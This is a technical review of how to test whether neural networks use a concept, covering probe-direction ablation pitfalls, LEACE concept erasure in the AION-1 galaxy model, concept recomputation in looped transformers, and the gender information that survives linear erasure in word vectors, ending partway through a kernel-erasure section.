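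Deleting a probe's direction changes the activations very little if they hardly vary along that direction. This can happen because researchers commonly rescale every coordinate to the same spread before they train a probe. To express the probe's direction in the original coordinates, they then divide each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation. Suppose two coordinates have equal weights of 1 but standard deviations of 0.1 and 2. Their weights become 10 and 0.5, so the direction now points almost entirely along the coordinate that hardly varies.

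Jiang compares the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions, and disregards a single-direction result if the ratio is below 3. The ratio was in the tens for most models, but for fine-tuned Mamba on parity it averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Deleting the probe's direction had reduced that model's performance by 0.02 percent, and Jiang no longer treats this result as evidence about what the model uses. Erasing the whole subspace removed almost all of the model's performance.

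Conversely, deleting a probe direction could do damage just because activations vary a lot along it. Jiang therefore also deleted random directions whose variance was within 20 percent of the probe direction's. The relative drop was at most 0.004 in all 32 comparisons.

The second mistake is to choose a layer by the highest probe accuracy when several layers tie. On the bracket task, probe accuracy was exactly 1.000 at two or more consecutive layers in every small model. For Mamba, this rule selected the third layer for two of the seeds and the fourth for the other two. Deleting the direction caused a drop of 0.12 to 0.14 at the third layer and no drop at the fourth. This difference comes from testing different layers, but averaging the results makes it look like random variation between models. Jiang now uses the earliest layer within half a point of the best accuracy.

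The third is to train the probe on one vector and edit another, which can happen without a warning in both Mamba and Pythia. A Mamba block returns its own output and the earlier residual stream separately, and the stream after the block is their sum, so code that stores only the earlier stream is one block behind. For Pythia, a common software library stores the last activation after the final normalisation, but an edit to the last block changes the vector before normalisation.

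Training the probe on the same vector that is edited can change the result substantially. An earlier version of Jiang's paper reported that deleting the probe's direction from fine-tuned Mamba caused a drop of less than 5 percent at every layer, and took this as a sign that the information was spread over many directions. When Jiang later trained the probe and made the edit on the same vector, the drop at layer 19 was 46 percent.

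The earlier version also compared two deletions in the last layer of Pythia, using brackets in real Python code. Deleting the probe's main direction lowered accuracy by 0.04 points, while deleting the direction of greatest variance lowered it by 58.7. Jiang now thinks the comparison cannot be fixed, because the probe was applied to the normalised vector while the edit changed the unnormalised one. The difference had seemed to show that the model relied on a much wider subspace than the one the probe had found.

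## A galaxy model in which erased information returns one block later

Jiang knew in advance that the small models used parity. With a galaxy model, researchers can have some of the same certainty on real data, because astronomers can measure a galaxy's properties with instruments and edit its image to see whether a property affects the prediction. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) did this for spatial extent, which is how widely a galaxy's light is spread. Removing the attention head from which extent was easiest to read barely changed the predictions. They then erased extent from the whole layer's output, and one attention step later a probe could read it almost as well as before.

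### Estimating redshift from brightness and images

The model, AION-1, belongs to a family of transformers trained on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars. Images, spectra and single measurements become tokens, and the model learns to predict hidden tokens from the others (Parker, Lanusse and colleagues, *AION-1*, 2025).

Zhang and colleagues used a version with about 300 million parameters and 12 layers, which they call blocks, each with 12 heads. They kept its weights fixed and trained a small readout on its output to predict redshift, the fraction by which the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light. More distant galaxies have higher redshifts. A spectrum gives a precise redshift but takes a long time to record, so astronomers often estimate redshift from photometry, the galaxy's brightness through a few colour filters.

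R² measures the share of the variation in true redshifts that the predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. On 13,551 test galaxies, a readout that used only photometry reached an R² of 0.869, and one that also used images reached 0.931.

Most of the image's influence passes through the first block. When Zhang and colleagues gave each galaxy another galaxy's image, R² fell to −0.13. Restoring only the first block's original contribution brought R² back to 0.931. In the opposite test, they replaced only the first block's contribution with the one from the wrong image, and R² fell to −0.11.

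### Changing a galaxy's extent in the image

To measure extent, Zhang and colleagues compared a galaxy's total light, F_total, with the light that falls within a small circle at its centre, F_centre:

extent = −2.5 log₁₀(F_centre / F_total)

The extent is 0.75 if half the light falls within the circle and 2.5 if only a tenth does. These values come from telescope data, so they don't depend on what the model represents.

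They then either replaced each image with a compact template, a small blob that looks like a single point of light, or blurred it heavily. They left the photometry unchanged and rescaled each edited image so that the part the model receives kept its original brightness. The compact template lowered R² from 0.931 to 0.556, and the blur lowered it to 0.766.

The damage depended on how extended the galaxy originally was. With the compact template, R² was 0.671 for the most compact fifth of galaxies and 0.309 for the most extended fifth. With the blur, it was 0.540 for the most compact fifth and 0.793 for the most extended. Each edit therefore did the most harm where it misrepresented the galaxy's extent the most. Any strange image might harm the readout, which never learned to work without a proper one, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this would have affected all the groups equally.

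This is good evidence that the model uses extent, although the edits also change other features. The compact template removes spiral arms and colour differences within the galaxy, and it removes more of these from large galaxies. A smaller galaxy with the same total brightness also has a brighter surface. The experiment shows that predictions depend on how light is distributed across the image, but it can't fully separate extent from the features that change with it.

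### Removing the head that best encodes extent

Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the output of each head in the first block, averaged over all tokens. The probe on head 1 predicted extent best, with an R² of 0.767 compared with 0.643 for the next best head. The head's behaviour also fitted a role in computing extent. Image tokens inside the galaxy attended mostly to the galaxy's brightest parts, and the main direction of variation in the head's output closely followed distance from the centre of the image. Anyone looking for the component that computes extent would probably have picked this head.

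Setting Head 1's output to zero lowered the redshift R² by only 0.0005, and the change was below 0.002 even among the most extended galaxies. Since zero may be an unnatural value, Zhang and colleagues also replaced each galaxy's Head 1 output with that of another galaxy with nearly the same redshift but a very different extent. They measured how far each prediction moved towards the other galaxy's prediction as a slope, with 1 meaning all the way and 0 meaning not at all. The slope was 0.008 when extended galaxies received the output of compact ones, and 0.003 when compact galaxies received the output of extended ones.

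Zeroing Head 3 in the same block lowered R² by 0.052, so the readout was sensitive enough to detect the loss of an important head. Redundancy better explains the null result for Head 1. A probe reading all twelve heads recovered extent with an R² of 0.891, and without Head 1 it still reached 0.771. Head 1 adds some information that the other eleven lack, but together they carry about as much as it does alone. Later blocks also receive the vectors that entered the first block, from which a probe could already read extent with an R² of 0.577. Later blocks may also have compensated for the loss of Head 1, but redundancy can explain the null result without this.

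### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Removing a head tests only that head's role. To test the role of extent itself, Zhang and colleagues used least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a method introduced by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023). Iterative nullspace projection trains one classifier after another, whereas LEACE calculates the whole edit at once from averages and covariances.

The method relies on Belrose and colleagues' proof that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The "if" direction follows because a linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation. When all classes share the same average activation, the probe's average output is therefore the same for every class, and variation around that average can't reduce the loss. This holds for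 every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises.

Equal class averages are in turn equivalent to zero covariance between the class labels and every coordinate of the activation. LEACE therefore only has to remove this covariance. For a concept described by a single number, the edit is

h' = h − sσ, where s = w·(h − μ) / (w·σ) and w = Σ⁻¹σ

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation coordinates. The vector σ lists each coordinate's covariance with the concept, and w points along the weights of the best least-squares probe. The covariance between w·h and the concept is w·σ, so dividing by w·σ gives s a covariance of 1 with the concept. Subtracting sσ then changes each coordinate's covariance with the concept from its value in σ to zero.

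Ordinary directional ablation measures and subtracts along the same direction. LEACE measures along w and subtracts along σ, which for a yes-or-no concept is the direction between the two class averages. If w and σ pointed the same way, LEACE would be mean ablation of that direction. Among all edits that multiply the activation by a fixed matrix and add a constant, LEACE achieves zero covariance between the activation and the concept with the smallest average squared change.

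In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the first coordinate and the concept z are each 1 or −1 at random, and the second coordinate is their sum. The last column shows directional ablation of the probe's direction, (−0.71, 0.71).

| Activation | z | After LEACE | Second coordinate deleted | Probe's direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
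| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

After LEACE, the activation no longer depends on z. Deleting the second coordinate also removes z, but the average squared change is 2 instead of 1. Deleting the probe's direction doesn't remove z, because the average is still higher for z = 1 than for z = −1. A new probe that predicts z = 1 whenever the first coordinate is above 1 gets three of the four cases right. This is one way an ablation can fail Jiang's refit check.

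The guarantee applies to a probe's loss, and other measures can give different results. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative when measured by ROC-AUC, which depends on ranking, even if texts with and without the concept have equal average scores. Suppose the scores are 1, 1 and −2 for three texts with the concept, and 0 for each of three texts without it. Both groups average 0, but if we pair each text from one group with each text from the other, the text with the concept ranks higher in two thirds of the pairs.

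The size of the edit can also affect conclusions about where a model uses a concept. Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing of parts of speech in BERT. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions but left the concept partly readable, and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 11. The damage at layer 6 may therefore have come largely from deleting so many dimensions.

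### Extent returns after the next attention step

Spatial extent is a continuous quantity, so the guarantee for AION-1 is that no linear regression on the edited activations can have a lower squared error than always predicting the average extent. Zhang and colleagues fitted the edit to the first block's output, averaged over each galaxy's tokens, and then applied it to every token. As a control, they fitted a second edit to randomly shuffled extent values. New probes at each later stage gave these R² values:

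| Stage | Extent, no edit | Extent, erased | Redshift, no edit | Redshift, erased | Redshift, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 output | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Block 2 output | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| Block 4 output | 0.928 | 0.916 | 0.866 | 0.837 | 0.857 |
| Block 8 output | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.901 | 0.857 | 0.894 |
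| Final output | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The erasure passes the refit check where Zhang and colleagues applied it, but a single attention step restores the R² for extent to within 0.003 of its normal value. Someone who checked only the first block and then found no change in behaviour might have concluded that the model doesn't use extent.

But the erasure still had an effect at the final output, where it lowered the redshift probe's R² by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for the control. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extent information in later blocks did not fully replace what they had erased.

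After block 2's attention, the redshift probe had recovered to within 0.006 of its normal score. The gap then widened because later blocks improved the redshift information less than they normally do. This would make sense if those blocks use the erased direction to work out redshift, and extent returns in a form they use less well.

However, the loss may not be entirely due to extent. The redshift probe's score fell by 0.105 immediately after the edit, before any later block could have used extent, so the erased direction must also have carried information about redshift. The control removes the same number of directions but may not change the activations by the same amount, and it comes from a single random shuffle. The final figures describe what a new linear probe can read, not what the trained readout predicts. The image edits are still the stronger evidence that the predictions depend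 on extent.

### Erasure from the average and erasure from each token

LEACE removed extent from the average over tokens, and the probes read that same average. Attention reads the individual tokens, which LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover. Extent may therefore have still been present in those tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that block 2 recomputed it.

Suppose an image has two tokens, one at the centre and one at the edge. After erasure, a compact galaxy has the values 1 at the centre and −1 at the edge, and an extended galaxy has −1 and 1. Both averages are 0, so a probe of the average can't distinguish the galaxies. But an attention head that gives the centre three quarters of its weight and the edge one quarter outputs 0.5 for the compact galaxy and −0.5 for the extended one. The tokens still contained the information about extent after erasure, and the head's unequal weights make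 it readable again.

This is plausible in AION-1, because extent depends on how light is distributed over an image, and each of the model's 576 image tokens covers a small patch. The next block could calculate extent from the pattern across patches, or it could pass on information already in the tokens in another form. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know whether the model recomputes the erased representation or forms a different one. Probing single tokens after the erasure, or fitting the erasure to single tokens, would help to decide.

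An edit fitted to averages can also distort the tokens. When Zhang and colleagues fitted such an edit to the output of Head 3, even the control with shuffled labels did more damage than removing the head. They therefore fitted that edit to individual tokens instead. The shuffled control for extent did much less damage, so distortion was probably a smaller problem there.

To stop a concept from returning, Belrose and colleagues erase it at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fit each edit to activations changed by the earlier edits, because an edit fitted to the intact model may miss the form in which the concept comes back. When they scrubbed parts of speech from LLaMA-30B, its prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.62. In Pythia-12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20. This is worse than the 2.66 from guessing by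 token frequency alone, so scrubbing may have damaged more than the model's knowledge of parts of speech.

Scrubbing extent from AION-1 would show how much the returned information matters. If the redshift R² fell much further than it did after a single erasure, later blocks must have been using the returned extent information. Each edit would have to work on individual tokens, because otherwise attention could use them to restore extent afterwards.

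The problem doesn't arise when the erasure comes after the last attention step. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase concepts from the embedding that an image classifier passes to its final part, which chooses the class. They also look for the smallest sets of concepts whose joint erasure changes the classification, which can reveal a dependence that erasing one concept at a time would miss.

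### A head that matters but is hard to read

Head 3 in the first block of AION-1 shows the opposite pattern to Head 1. Zeroing Head 3 removed about 85 percent of the overall gain from images. Images help most with dusty galaxies, whose light is dimmer and redder because dust absorbs part of it. Among the dustiest fifth of galaxies, zeroing the head lowered R² from 0.863 to 0.754, slightly below the 0.774 reached with photometry alone.

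Zhang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the other eleven heads in the block with their averages, so that only Head 3 still responded to the individual galaxy. R² was 0.928, almost the full 0.931. Head 3 is thus necessary for most of the gain, and the other heads are needed for little of it.

A search based on probes would not have found this. Head 3 ranked sixth of twelve for redshift and last for extent. It ranked first for dust, but with an R² of only 0.264. A nonlinear probe of the head reached 0.397, well below the 0.589 that a linear probe reaches at the model's final output. Zhang and colleagues tested several operations that astronomers would expect the head to perform, such as correcting brightness for dust in the Milky Way, and found no support for any of them.

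Ablating Head 3 at only some token positions greatly understated its importance. For the dustiest galaxies, removing it from the 112 central image tokens had 3 percent of the effect of removing it from all 576 image tokens, and removing it from the other 464 had 42 percent. These effects add up to less than half of the total, even though the two groups cover the whole image. A null result from one group would therefore have been weak evidence about the head's importance.

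Zhang and colleagues also erased dust from Head 3's output with LEACE, this time fitted to individual tokens. The probe's R² for dust fell from 0.264 to 0.014, but the redshift predictions for the dustiest galaxies got no worse than with a shuffled control. This null result is easier to trust than the one for Head 1, because a similar erasure, of the difference between the predictions with and without images, lowered R² by 0.019 more than its control did. The head's importance therefore probably doesn't come from the linear dust information in its output. The model could still use nonlinear dust information from Head 3, which LEACE is not guaranteed to remove.

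## Looped transformers that rebuild a deleted concept

In the galaxy model, a probe could read spatial extent again one attention step after its erasure, but it was unclear whether the model had recomputed it. Looped transformers are a good place to look for recomputation because they run the same layers several times on each input, so a later pass may rebuild what an earlier one lost. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) deleted one concept direction from the second of four passes in such a model, and all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they deleted ten directions there, only 6 of the 42 stayed correct.

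### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block, which gives it more steps of computation without more parameters. Wang and Reid studied two looped models and used Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer transformer, as a baseline.

Ouro-2.6B runs all of its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 steps. Its developers trained it to predict the next token at the end of every loop. Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters, repeats only a core of four layers and runs two opening layers and two closing layers once each. Wang and Reid ran the core 16 times. Huginn's developers computed the training loss only on the final output.

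The two models also receive the prompt differently. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) calls Ouro a carry loop, because the prompt enters once and reaches later loops only through the state each loop passes on. Huginn is a re-read loop, in which every repetition of the core receives the opening layers' encoding of the prompt again.

### The Jacobian lens

Wang and Reid didn't train probes to find their concept directions. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 and which starts from the effect of an activation on the model's output. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. It gives the change in each coordinate of a later vector for a small change in each coordinate of an earlier one. The lens averages this matrix over many prompts and token positions:

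J = average of ∂h_later / ∂h_earlier

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that the averaging separates a model's general disposition to say a word from its disposition in one particular context. If u is a token's row in the output matrix, the lens direction for that token is

d = Jᵀu / |Jᵀu|

Ignoring normalisation, a small step along d raises the token's logit more, on average, than a step of the same length in any other direction. Unlike a probe's direction, a lens direction therefore comes with some evidence that the output is sensitive to it. However, the lens misses any concept that the model represents but isn't currently using to predict the next token.

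Averaging can hide real effects, because slopes with opposite signs on different prompts cancel out. Wang and Reid found that this cancellation gets worse as the number of layers between the two vectors grows. A lens fitted to Ouro's final output showed mostly punctuation in the first three loops, so they fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop. A direction from the loop-2 lens therefore changes what Ouro would predict if it stopped after loop 2, but it may have no effect on the answer two loops later.

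### Deleting one direction or ten

Wang and Reid took questions that each model answered correctly and deleted the direction for the concept each question was about. For a question about the capital of France, this would be the direction for "France". They deleted the direction at every token position, in the middle layers where the lens works best.

For the wider deletion, they first ran the model undisturbed and searched for the ten lens directions that best reconstruct each vector. The search picks the best-matching direction, subtracts what the chosen directions explain, and repeats. In a second run they removed all ten at once:

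h' = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the ten directions. The table shows how many answers stayed correct. For Ouro, the early stage is loop 2, the last stage is loop 4, and "all" means loops 2 to 4. For Huginn, the stages are the last three of four windows of repetitions, each with its own lens, and the early stage is the second-to-last window.

| Deleted | Where | Ouro, of 42 | Huginn, of 28 |
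|---|---|---|---|
| One concept direction | Early stage only | 42 | 28 |
| One concept direction | Last stage only | 32 | 17 |
| One concept direction | All | 30 | 17 |
| Ten best-fitting directions | Early stage only | 6 | 27 |
| Ten best-fitting directions | Last stage only | 0 | 0 |
| Ten best-fitting directions | All | 0 | 1 |
| Ten random token directions | All | 37 | 26 |

Deleting the direction of a single unrelated word changed no answers in any model, so the loss from deleting a single direction depends on which concept that direction carries.

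An ablation in Ouro apparently has to include the last loop but needn't cover the others, since deletion in loop 4 alone did nearly as much damage as deletion in all three loops. Wang and Reid conclude that the ablation must span every remaining loop, but the counts don't support a claim that strong.

The result for ten directions in loop 2 shows that this loop carries something later loops can't replace, but it is less clear that this is the concept. The search picks the directions that best fit the vector, and these may include the answer itself or other words the question depends on. Deleting only the answer's direction in loops 2 to 4 left 8 of 42 answers correct. The random control matches the number of directions but not how much of the vector they remove, and random directions probably remove far less than the best-fitting ten.

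In Qwen, deleting ten directions instead of one only reduced the number of answers that survived from 26 to 23 out of 36. This may be because removing ten lens directions changes Qwen's activations less than Ouro's. Fifty of these directions accounted for 4.3 percent of the variance in Qwen's activations and 21.5 percent in Ouro's.

### What happens between Ouro's loops

Wang and Reid explain the null result in loop 2 by proposing that loop 3 can restore the deleted direction. They call the state at the end of each loop a checkpoint, because training made it directly readable by the output step. In their account, each loop decodes its conclusions into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop encodes them again in the form its middle layers use.

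They traced the concept "Italy" through the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In loop 1, the lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy", which is not in the prompt, appeared in loop 2 and remained readable in loops 3 and 4. They then used averaged Jacobians to map the loop-2 vectors forward. The mapped vector still contained "Italy" within loop 2. After mapping into loop 3, its "Italy" component was only about a tenth as large as in loop 3's own vector, and no larger than its components for control words. In Qwen, a similar map preserved the concept across 39 layers.

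Wang and Reid describe the concept as destroyed at the boundary, but the map is linear and averaged over prompts, so its failure shows only that loop 3 does not receive "Italy" in a fixed linear form. The information must still cross the boundary, since Ouro is given the prompt only once. The deletion in loop 2 covered every token position, so loop 3 must have rebuilt the concept from the parts of the vectors that the deletion left unchanged. The null result therefore depends on both redundancy and recomputation.

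Ouro still uses the concept "France" in loop 4, its last loop, because deleting the direction there made 10 of 42 answers fail. This counts against the simpler explanation that loop 1 had already found the answer and the later loops did not need the concept. If the deletion in loop 2 had removed the concept for good, some of those 10 answers should have failed then too, but none did. Reading the concept in loop 3 after deleting it in loop 2 would test more directly whether the model rebuilds it.

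The recovery is clearer in experiments where Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another. They exchanged the coordinates along the two concepts' directions and counted how often the answer changed to match the new concept. It did so in 38 percent of 192 trials when they maintained the swap through loops 2 to 4, compared with 21 percent when they swapped only in loop 2, 29 percent only in loop 3 and 25 percent only in loop 4.

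The single-loop swaps failed for different reasons. When a swap in loop 2 failed, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop but fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. We would expect this if later loops rebuild the original concept. No later loop could undo a swap in loop 4, but the original answer already ranked first when that loop began, and the swap raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11.

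The benefit of a longer intervention also varied with the concept, even within one model. For countries, a swap in loop 2 alone worked in 31 of 48 trials and a swap in all three loops worked in 33. For months, the numbers were 0 and 16.

The pattern persisted in a version of Ouro further trained to reason step by step. Deleting one direction in loop 2 left 97 percent of answers intact, while deleting ten left 11 percent intact.

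### Huginn receives the prompt again

In Huginn, deleting even ten directions in the second-to-last window had almost no effect, while deletion in the last window caused all the damage. Huginn has no checkpoints that would explain this. Its state passes unchanged from one repetition to the next, and a concept computed by the second or third repetition stays readable through all sixteen.

The concept seems to depend on the prompt encoding that the core receives at each repetition, rather than simply being stored in the state. Wang and Reid tested this by changing that encoding. When they removed it from the eighth repetition on, the right answer's median rank went from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and then to about 40,000, which is chance. Huginn always receives this input in normal use, so the collapse could partly be a reaction to an unnatural state.

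A second experiment avoided that problem by replacing the encoding with that of another prompt that differed in one word. The final answer changed to suit the new prompt in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement began at the twelfth repetition. The old answer faded within about two repetitions. Huginn therefore keeps a concept readable by repeatedly computing it from the prompt, and a deletion lasts only until the experimenter stops applying it or the repetitions run out.

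A small example shows why the timing of a deletion matters. Suppose each repetition keeps a fifth of the concept's coordinate and adds 0.8 from the prompt. Undisturbed, the coordinate settles at 1. If a deletion sets it to 0, the next three repetitions bring it to 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992. The coordinate therefore recovers almost fully from a deletion four repetitions before the end, but stays at 0 if the deletion comes after the last repetition.

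Some evidence suggests that looped models settle in this way. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped models each layer's state converges to its own fixed point, so the loop repeats the same cycle. But convergence in an ordinary run doesn't guarantee that the state will return to its fixed point after every deletion. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* points out that a disturbance may instead grow with each pass.

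The lens complicates the comparison with Ouro because Huginn's lens directions are valid only for about two repetitions before the point to which they were fitted. A null result from an earlier window could therefore partly reflect directions that no longer fit by the end. Ouro and Huginn also differ in training, size and design, and Wang and Reid had only one of each, so they can't say which difference matters most.

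### Regrowth in a model without loops

An ordinary transformer can rebuild something too, provided enough layers remain. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied merged models, which combine the weight changes from separate fine-tuning on two or more tasks. Zhu ran each prompt through the original model (0), the two fine-tuned versions (A and B) and the merged model (AB), then calculated the interaction term at each layer:

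I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0

If a coordinate is 1.0 in the original model, 1.4 and 1.3 in the two fine-tuned versions, and 1.9 in the merged model, the interaction is 0.2. Subtracting it leaves 1.7, the value we would get if the two changes added up.

Zhu subtracted the whole term at one layer of a merged Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, and measured it again at the end. The term regrew to 1.00 of its normal size after erasure at depth 3, 0.99 at depth 8, 0.94 at depth 14 and 0.84 at depth 20. The early erasures had almost no effect on the output. For a merge of coding and safety training, erasure at depth 25 removed 56 percent of the interaction Zhu measured in the output.

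The term regrows because the layers after the erasure still contain both weight changes and produce an interaction again. No component needs to respond specifically to the loss. When Zhu pushed the activation by the same amount in other directions, the term also returned to nearly its original direction, but the rest of the activation did not return to its normal course. Zhu therefore distinguishes this regrowth from self-repair.

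Zhu computes the interaction term separately for every prompt, and it need not correspond to anything a person could name. It is therefore not a concept direction, and the percentages don't carry over to concepts. The dependence on depth is more useful, because an early erasure leaves more layers in which the missing part can form again. A null result after an early erasure is therefore weaker evidence that the model didn't use what was erased.

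How long the erasure lasts also matters. Erasing the interaction term once, early on, did not repair some merged models that performed badly, but the models could have rebuilt the term afterwards. Zhu also kept erasing it at every position, and performance still did not recover, which is good evidence that the interaction was not causing the poor performance.

An experimenter can test a concept direction in much the same way, by starting the deletion at different layers and continuing it to the end of the model. If deleting the direction at one layer has no effect but a continued deletion does, later layers probably restored the concept or used the direction for something else. Deleting it only at late layers is not enough, because the model may have finished using the concept by then.

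### Recovery through further training

In all of these experiments the model's weights stayed fixed, and the concept returned within a single forward pass. A model can also regain a lost concept through further training. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ranked the neurons of small language models that label names in text by how differently they respond to names of places, then set the weights of the top half to zero. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its labels that are right. The score for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then rose to 0.915 after two rounds of retraining.

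The concept moved to neurons in earlier layers, often ones that had already responded to related words. These neurons then responded to a mixture of old and new concepts. However, pruning half of a model's neurons damages much more than one concept. In DistilGPT2, another of the models, removing the same number of neurons at random did more harm than removing the place-name neurons.

Recovery of this kind doesn't weaken the original ablation result. DistilBERT's collapse shows that its performance depended on the pruned neurons as they were, and it then relearned the labels from the retraining data. Relearning also can't explain why an ablation has no effect when the model isn't retrained.

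Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, worked out how a concept comes back in a simple linear model. The input has wanted features and one unwanted feature, x_u. An encoder W turns the input into an activation, a fixed projection P deletes the directions that carry x_u, and a readout w makes the prediction from the rest. During gradient descent, the part of the encoder that handles x_u changes at the rate

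dW_u/dt = −(Pw) × average of (δ x_u)

where δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. Since Pw has no component along the deleted directions, the old encoding of x_u stays frozen. A new encoding grows along Pw, the direction that the readout already uses for the wanted features. It begins to grow immediately, because deleting a useful feature leaves errors that are correlated with it.

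Suppose the model should predict x_c + 0.5x_u, where the two features are independent with variance 1. The encoder writes x_c to the first coordinate and x_u to the second, and the readout is (1, 0.5). The projection deletes the second coordinate, so Pw is (1, 0) and the prediction is x_c. With half the squared error as the loss, δ is −0.5x_u. One training step of size 0.1 then changes W_u from (0, 1) to (0.05, 1). The second coordinate is unchanged, but the readout now receives a little of x_u through the first.

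A newly trained linear probe can find such an encoding. Fel and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised language models during training for relying on a sycophancy direction. The original direction's ROC-AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe still separated the examples perfectly. Because they didn't delete the direction, their result matches the linear model only approximately.

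Fel and colleagues tried finding and deleting the new direction as well, repeatedly, while training a small network with nonlinear layers. When they updated the projection every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between updates, and each new deletion also removed some of the wanted features. When they updated it every 10 steps or more often, linear probes found almost nothing. But a nonlinear probe could still predict the feature with an R² of 0.99, and the network's accuracy after a fresh deletion was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806. In this single run of a toy network, the concept had moved into a form that linear erasure could not remove and that the next nonlinear layer could still use.

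## Gender information that survives linear erasure

In Fel and colleagues' toy network, a feature took on a nonlinear form while training repeatedly deleted its linear encoding. Ordinary word vectors also keep gender information after linear erasure, even though they aren't trained against deletion. Gender is a common test case for erasure methods, so it also shows how much information researchers can remove and what else they lose.

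### Debiased word vectors

A word embedding gives each word a fixed vector, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vectors pick up stereotypes, such as an association between "nurse" and "she". A correction method from 2016 deletes a gender direction from the vectors of all words except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". Another, from 2018, trains new vectors that concentrate gender information in the last coordinate, which users can drop.

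Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested both debiasing methods on the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They measured bias by each word's original position along the direction from "she" to "he". They then sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters using k-means, which groups vectors by distance without using labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias in 92.5 percent of cases for the first method and 85.6 percent for the second, compared with 99.9 and 100 percent without debiasing.

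Gonen and Goldberg also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It scored 88.9 percent after the first method and 96.5 percent after the second, compared with more than 98 percent on the original vectors. They explain that debiasing hardly changes the distances between ordinary words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to female words such as "she" than to male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which are also stereotyped as female.

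The experiment shows that gender information remains after the gender direction is removed, but not that the remaining information is nonlinear. K-means assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the two clusters is flat, and a linear classifier could sort these 1,000 words at least as well as the clusters do. Much of the remaining information was probably redundant, with other directions also encoding gender linearly.

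### A concept that linear probes miss

Suppose class A consists of the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both classes average (0, 0), so neither coordinate covaries with the class. A logistic regression trained on these vectors learns weights of zero and gives each class a probability of one half for every vector. LEACE, which removes covariance with the concept, would leave the vectors unchanged. But the product of the two coordinates still distinguishes the classes, since it is 1 for every vector in class A and −1 for every vector in class B.

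A transformer could easily use a concept in this form, because the layer after a linear erasure can recover the class with two MLP neurons. One neuron outputs h₁ + h₂ when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for −(h₁ + h₂). Their outputs add up to 2 for class A and 0 for class B.

Linear erasure gives the classes equal averages but can leave other differences between them, for example in how widely the vectors spread or how their coordinates vary together. A nonlinear probe can use any of these differences to predict the class.

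### Erasing gender in a kernel space

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to remove nonlinear traces by first making them linear. A kernel method in effect replaces each vector h with a longer list of features, Φ(h), which may include products of coordinates. If we add the product of the two coordinates in the example as a third coordinate, (1, 1) becomes (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1) becomes (1, −1, −1). The third coordinate separates the classes linearly, so a projection can delete that coordinate.

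To find what to delete, they set up a contest between a classifier with weights θ, which tries to predict the gender label y, and a projection P, which removes one direction to make that prediction as poor as possible:

min over θ, max over P of the sum of loss(y, θ·PΦ(h))

A small neural network then converts the result back into an ordinary word vector. This conversion can only be approximate, because some results don't correspond exactly to any word vector. For example, setting the third feature of (1, 1, 1) to zero gives (1, 1, 0), but no two-dimensional vector has these features, because the third must be the product of the first two, which is 1.

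Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, with words labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, classifiers predicted the label with more than 99 percent accuracy, whichever kernel they used. The table shows their percentage accuracy after erasure, with chance at about 50 percent.

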